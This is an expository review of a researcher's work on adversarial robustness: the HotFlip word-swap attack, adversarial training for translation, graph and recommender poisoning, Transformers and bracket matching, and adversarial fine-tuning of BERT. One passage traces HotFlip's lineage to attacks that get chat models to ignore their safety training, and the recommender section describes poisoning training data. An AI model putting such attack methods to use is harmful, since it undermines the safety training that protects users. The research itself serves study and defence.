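| Random, keyboard and natural noise | 34.55 | 30.74 | 34.01 | 7.08 | 25.20 |
| White-box examples | 37.15 | 23.65 | 7.78 | 31.94 | 27.40 |
| Ensemble | 37.81 | 30.27 | 34.42 | 30.01 | 32.30 |

Training on three kinds of typo barely helped against the white-box attack, and training on white-box examples barely helped against random noise. The "ensemble" model, whose altered training text was half white-box examples and half natural and random noise, did well on every test and doubled the average score. On clean text, it lost no accuracy in French, but its BLEU score fell by 0.3 points in German and one point in Czech. With a faster way of generating the white-box examples, training on them took about three times as long as usual.

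The scores against the white-box attack probably overstate robustness, because the test attack made one edit to every word at the same time, just as the training attack did. The news classifier, by contrast, was tested against a stronger search than the one used in its training, and the attack still usually succeeded. The translation team did not report how the ensemble performed against the controlled and targeted attacks.

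Ordinary typos have since become less of a problem. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) found that newer multilingual systems and large language models cope far better with many kinds of noise than earlier systems did, even when both score about the same on clean text. None of the open language models they tested had used any technique designed to make them robust to noise. But their result concerns noise, and a model that handles typos well may still fail when an attacker uses its gradients to choose the edits.

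### From text to graphs

In the dissertation, Ebrahimi applied the same subtraction to graphs. A graph neural network classifies an item partly by its neighbours, for example by guessing the topic of a Reddit post from other posts with the same commenters. To replace one link with another, the attacker chooses the pair in which the new link's derivative exceeds the old link's by the most. On the Reddit data, replacing 15% of the links this way cut the F1 score from 95.81 to 50.98, while random replacements had little effect.

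Another experiment targeted film recommendations. To spoil the system's predictions for other ratings, Ebrahimi had 20 of 943 users add, change and remove ratings before it was trained. The attack used the gradients of one recommender but also raised the errors of two others with different designs. It affected popular films and active users most.

Ebrahimi tested five defences. One taught the network to give less weight to suspicious links, and the other four made it less sensitive to changes in the neighbours' features. With 15% of the Reddit links replaced, the defence based on links scored 90.40, and the others scored between 94.38 and 95.62. The best defence trained the network on worst-case noise in all the neighbours' features and did not lower the score on clean data.

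Some of this protection may come from ignoring the neighbours. On Pubmed, a network of medical papers linked by citations, the score of one of the feature defences fell only from 87.30 on clean data to 87.10 under the heaviest attack. But a plain network that uses no links scores 87.4, and the undefended graph network scored 89.50 on clean data, so this defence lost the whole benefit of using links.

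The dissertation ends by comparing the three kinds of model. The news classifier was vulnerable mainly to white-box attacks, while almost any change could break the translation models. Graph models withstood random changes but not attacks transferred from another model. Ebrahimi left open why the models differed and how to guarantee mathematically that a language model is robust.

### HotFlip's later influence

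The search method has outlasted the character-level models for which Ebrahimi and colleagues designed it. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) describe HotFlip as pioneering work and trace AutoPrompt back to it. AutoPrompt, a 2020 method, uses similar swaps to find extra prompt words meant to improve how models such as BERT perform tasks like judging sentiment. Later researchers extended this work to attacks that get chat models to ignore their safety training.

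Much of the later work drops HotFlip's condition that a person should still be able to read the text. Melamed and colleagues studied machine-made prompts that have nearly the same effect on a model as an ordinary sentence. For a sentence about a boy called Tom playing in the grass, the matching prompt begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles". Such prompts use more rare words than normal text, and a simple classifier could distinguish the two using the model's internal activity.

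*BayesPrompt* (2026), a paper on finding human-readable prompts, credits Ebrahimi and colleagues with introducing gradient-based search over discrete tokens, the words or word pieces that a model reads. Papernot and colleagues had already used gradients in a 2016 attack, so it is more exact to say that HotFlip introduced scoring every swap through the one-hot vector.

That scoring step now has uses other than attack. *ADAPT* (2026) discusses it as part of the search for text that strongly activates a particular feature inside a language model, which helps researchers work out what the feature represents. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses HotFlip to protect a model from being copied, by choosing the word swaps in its written reasoning that should most hinder another model from learning from it.

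## Research at Visa on how Transformers handle structure

Ebrahimi's dissertation left open why some kinds of model break more easily than others. At Visa, Ebrahimi studied how well one kind, the Transformer, keeps track of structure. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang used strings of brackets for this in 2020, and Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang used English sentences in 2021.

A Transformer relies on self-attention, which updates each word's vector using the vectors of other words. The network multiplies each word's vector by three tables of weights to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The new vector for word i is a weighted average of the values:

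aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ).

The weight αᵢⱼ is large when word i's query matches word j's key, and the weights for each word add up to one. Each layer has several "heads" that do this calculation in parallel with different tables. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. This design seems better suited to nested structure, and by 2018 some researchers had concluded that a network needs recurrence to handle it.

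### Matching brackets

A string of brackets is balanced if every opening bracket has a partner of the same type and no pairs cross. For example, "([])" is balanced, but "([)]" is not. Researchers use these strings as a simple model of grammar because clauses can nest inside one another in much the same way.

At each position in a string, the network had to give every symbol that could come next. After "[()]([", for example, the next symbol could be "(", "[" or "]". A string counted as correct only if the network got the full set right at every position.

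A conventional program would solve this with a stack, a pile that it can only add to or take from at the top. For "([])", the program puts "(" and then "[" on the pile. When "]" arrives, the program removes "[", which leaves "(" on top. The next symbol can be ")" or a new opening bracket, but not "]". After the final ")", the pile is empty, and only an opening bracket can follow.

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a small self-attention network, which has no stack, on 32,000 strings of up to 50 symbols and tested it on longer strings. The network had two layers of four heads each. They also trained LSTMs with about the same number of weights. They trained two versions of each network, one with an extra symbol, T, at the start of every string. The table gives the percentage of test strings each network got entirely right.

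| Network | Two bracket types, length 76–100 | Two types, 102–126 | Four types, 76–100 | Four types, 102–126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention without T | 14.52 | 0.006 | 42.94 | 9.08 |
| Self-attention with T | 93.34 | 58.82 | 93.78 | 72.38 |
| LSTM without T | 88.30 | 73.20 | 78.92 | 60.24 |
| LSTM with T | 87.00 | 70.90 | 76.66 | 55.90 |

The starting symbol greatly improved self-attention's results and slightly worsened the LSTM's. The 0.006% figure may be a misprint, since it amounts to less than one of the 5,000 strings at that length, but the network clearly failed. With two bracket types, self-attention with the starting symbol beat the LSTM on the shorter test strings and lost to it on the longer ones. With three or four types, it beat the LSTM at both lengths.

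T probably helps because attention weights have to add up to one. When no bracket is open, a head still has to put its weight somewhere, and T gives it a fixed place that can stand for an empty stack. In the trained network's second layer, almost all the weight fell on one symbol, either the last unmatched opening bracket or T. In "([])", for example, the weight at "]" goes to "(", which would then be on top of the stack.

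The team also measured how often this happened. They called a string compatible with a stack if, for each closing bracket they checked, at least one head gave its largest weight to the right opening bracket. The network with T was fully compatible at the lengths used in training and mostly so on longer strings. Without T, compatibility was almost zero for two bracket types, even on strings of 40 to 50 symbols that the network solved almost perfectly. That network must have used another method, which did not carry over to longer strings.

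For the networks with T, compatibility and accuracy both fell as strings got longer, with a correlation of about 0.9 or higher. This fits the idea that the network imitates a stack, but longer strings would probably lower both even if it did not. The team did not change the attention weights to see whether the predictions changed as expected, which would have been a stronger test.

### Hahn's limit and a proof for bounded nesting

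The results are consistent with a theorem that Michael Hahn published in 2020, which implies that Transformers will fail on strings with two bracket types once the strings are long enough. A network can succeed at 100 symbols and fail at 100,000, and the accuracy of Ebrahimi's network was already falling fast by 126 symbols.

In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) limited how deeply the brackets can nest, which brought theory and experiment closer together. They argued that a limit is realistic for language because people rarely embed clauses in the middle of other clauses more than three deep. They proved that a two-layer self-attention network can do the task for any chosen limit, and showed how to build one.

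The first layer of Yao and colleagues' network computes the depth, or number of open brackets, at each position. It counts each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, and averages them. After "([]" the average is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3, which corresponds to a depth of 1 at position 3. The second layer then attends to the most recent opening bracket with the same depth, which is "(". Ebrahimi and colleagues had seen this pattern in their trained network. Yao and colleagues note the match, and suggest that the pattern weakens in deeper strings because it is hard for a network to learn a depth count that works at any depth.

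Their construction needs slightly more precise numbers as strings get longer. It also depends on layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector and can magnify small differences. Hahn's limit for ordinary attention assumes that these differences stay small.

Because a proof that a suitable network exists does not guarantee that training will find it, Yao and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 700 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 1,400. Networks that used either of two standard position encodings did poorly on the longer strings, while those that encoded position as a single, steadily rising number had near-perfect accuracy. Position encoding may also have been part of the problem for Ebrahimi's network. The two teams' scores are not directly comparable, though, because Yao and colleagues scored the prediction of closing brackets, while Ebrahimi's team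 required the whole string to be right.

### Grammar after adversarial fine-tuning

BERT learns about language by predicting missing words. Fine-tuning then adapts it to one task, such as telling good film reviews from bad ones, and can damage its other abilities. Several teams had found that adversarial training improves the results of fine-tuning, and *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?* looks for the reason. The team used the same min-max objective as the dissertation, in which training minimises the loss under the worst noise δ of length at most ε. Here the noise changes the numbers in a text's word vectors. The quickest way to choose it is a single step along the gradient g:

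δ = ε g / ‖g‖.

For example, if ε is 0.2 and the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, the noise is (0.12, 0.16). In most of their experiments, Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang took 20 smaller steps and shrank the noise whenever it passed the limit.

Adding noise to a word's vector almost never produces the vector of another word, so this method creates no readable altered text. HotFlip's adversarial training, by contrast, used misspelled words. Researchers usually add noise to word vectors to make a model work better on new text, and resistance to attack is a secondary aim.

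The team fine-tuned BERT with and without the noise on four classification tasks, covering encyclopedia entries (the DBpedia dataset), subjective and objective sentences, news articles, and film reviews. They then tested how much grammar each model had kept. In one kind of test, the model scores two candidates for a gap, such as "insulted" and "died" in "A teacher wasn't ___ by Julie". The pronoun version tests whether a pronoun agrees with its antecedent, the noun it refers back to. For dependency parsing, the team trained a simple add-on to predict from BERT's vectors which word each word depends on. Ebrahimi had used such dependencies to classify relations in 2015.

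The table compares ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning. The last two columns give accuracy on the original task after the team shuffled the words in each text.

| Fine-tuned on | Pronouns, ordinary | Pronouns, adversarial | Parsing, ordinary | Parsing, adversarial | Shuffled, ordinary | Shuffled, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 95.06% | 93.54% | 74.85% | 76.39% | 94.57% | 93.95% |
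| Subjectivity | 73.66% | 89.38% | 72.73% | 74.78% | 81.21% | 72.62% |
| News | 65.00% | 90.68% | 69.74% | 73.97% | 90.24% | 88.63% |
| Film reviews | 69.48% | 89.97% | 66.59% | 74.19% | 71.25% | 68.55% |

Before fine-tuning, BERT scored 95.26% on pronouns and 79.29% on parsing. After ordinary training on news, it scored 65.00% on pronouns, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 90.68% after adversarial training. Adversarial training improved parsing most on film reviews, where it scored 74.19%, compared with 66.59% after ordinary training.

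The abstract reports relative gains of "up to 38%" on pronouns and "up to 11%" on parsing. The pronoun score rose 25.68 points from 65.00, or 39.5%, so the printed 38% is slightly too low. The parsing score rose 7.60 points from 66.59, or 11.4%.

The team treats a larger drop in accuracy on shuffled text as a good sign, since a model that uses word order should do worse without it. Adversarial training led to a larger drop than ordinary training on all four datasets. On the subjectivity dataset, accuracy fell from 96.76% to 81.21% with ordinary training and from 96.47% to 72.62% with adversarial training.

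### How well the explanation holds up

The pronoun result probably overstates the benefit. The team chose the noise size ε from four values using the same collection of grammar tests that supplied the pronoun scores, while ordinary fine-tuning had no equivalent setting to tune on those tests. On a second collection that also tests pronoun agreement, the two news models scored 95.02% and 98.08%, a gap of three points instead of almost 26. The parsing results are better evidence because the team did not use them to choose ε.

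The team also fine-tuned each model only once and averaged the ten best saved versions from that run, so the results don't show how much scores would vary between runs. On DBpedia, each kind of training did better on four of the eight grammar tests. On the other three datasets, adversarial training did better in 22 of the 24 comparisons, which is a consistent pattern but comes from only three pairs of models.

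The bigger problem is that the experiments can't show that preserving grammar makes a model better at its task, though they give good evidence that adversarial training preserves it. The abstract calls the partial preservation of BERT's grammar "the key to the success" of adversarial training. But on the original tasks, with the words in their normal order, the models trained with 20-step noise were slightly less accurate than the ordinary ones on all four datasets. On news, for example, accuracy was 93.72% with the noise and 94.34% without it.

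Adversarial training may simply change BERT less overall. On every dataset, the models trained with 20-step noise predicted missing words more like the original BERT did. Grammar could be just one of many abilities these models keep as a result.

### Words that dominate a sentence

In the second half of the paper, Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang look for the cause inside the model. They suggest that ordinary fine-tuning lets a few words dominate. If "stunning" is enough to label a film review, self-attention can give that word a large weight everywhere, and the vectors of the other words become more similar.

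They tested this by simplifying the vectors. At each layer, a sentence is represented as a table with one row of numbers for each word. The team replaced one layer's table with an approximation in which every row was a multiple of the same row, or a mixture of just two rows, and passed the result to the next layer. Accuracy fell further in the adversarially trained models. The team concludes that these models' vectors hold more information, although the result also means the models are less robust to this kind of damage.

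Ebrahimi had earlier used gradients to find the most harmful edits. Here the team used them to measure how much each word affects the others. The influence of word j on word i at a given layer is

Sᵢⱼ = ‖ ∂‖hᵢ‖ / ∂xⱼ ‖,

where xⱼ is the input vector of word j and hᵢ is the vector of word i at that layer. The team built a tree from the strongest influences, with the most influential word at the root. In three examples from film reviews, the ordinary model's tree was flat, with "tentative", "stunning" or "price" linked directly to every other word. The adversarially trained model's trees were two or three levels deep. The same difference appeared on average across the four datasets.

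A deeper tree is not necessarily a grammatical one, and the team did not check these trees against correct parses. The trees show that influence is spread more evenly after adversarial training, but the connection with grammar is still a conjecture. The team recommends new fine-tuning methods that directly aim to preserve grammar. They also note that spreading influence more evenly has a drawback, because people who want to explain a prediction often prefer a model that relies on only a few words.

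### Payments, events and later patents

The payments work also combines data on separate items with data on the links between them. The forecasting system by Yeh and colleagues uses 14 measures for each country, recorded hourly over the past week, and a count of how often cards issued there were used in each of 233 countries and regions over the past 30 days. The links matter because two countries can have similar histories and still behave differently, as Australia and New Zealand did in the team's data. The system estimates a chosen figure for the next 24 hours and the previous 24, because some actual figures, such as fraud rates, take more than a week to arrive.

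MEE, a 2022 dataset, is for information extraction, which Ebrahimi also worked on in the early years in Oregon. The Ebrahimi credited on MEE is almost certainly the same person, because the affiliation is also Oregon and the username in the e-mail address matches the GitHub account that hosts the code for the 2018 translation paper by Ebrahimi and colleagues.

Event extraction has three steps. In "The soldiers were hit by the forces", a system has to find the entities ("soldiers" and "forces"), identify "hit" as an attack, and label the soldiers as the victim and the forces as the attacker. Pouran Ben Veyseh and colleagues hired 60 freelancers to label 31,226 five-sentence passages from Wikipedia in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Turkish, Hindi, Japanese and Korean. Their dataset has about 50,000 events. ACE 2005, the standard dataset, has 11,000 and covers three languages.

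Existing systems did much worse in languages they had not been trained on. One trained on English scored an F1 of 73.14 for finding events in English and 40.22 in Korean. The team also found that training on Polish worked slightly better than training on English for four of the six other languages, and suggested that Polish has richer event patterns. A simpler explanation is that the Polish passages contain more events. The team used 3,500 passages from each language, but by its own counts the Polish passages average 2.4 events each and the English ones about 1.4.

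Patent Leaderboard dates the two restaurant patents to January 2022 and April 2023. Dong and colleagues' system can start from a traveller's favourite restaurants at home and look for the most similar ones in a new city. Its graph contains only restaurants, so it is much smaller than one that also includes every cardholder.

The June 2025 patent on biased datasets is closer to Ebrahimi's research on language. Its inventors are Ebrahimi, Minje Choi and Wei Zhang, and its title includes the term "unadversarial training". The name suggests that the method changes inputs to lower the loss, the opposite of what HotFlip does.
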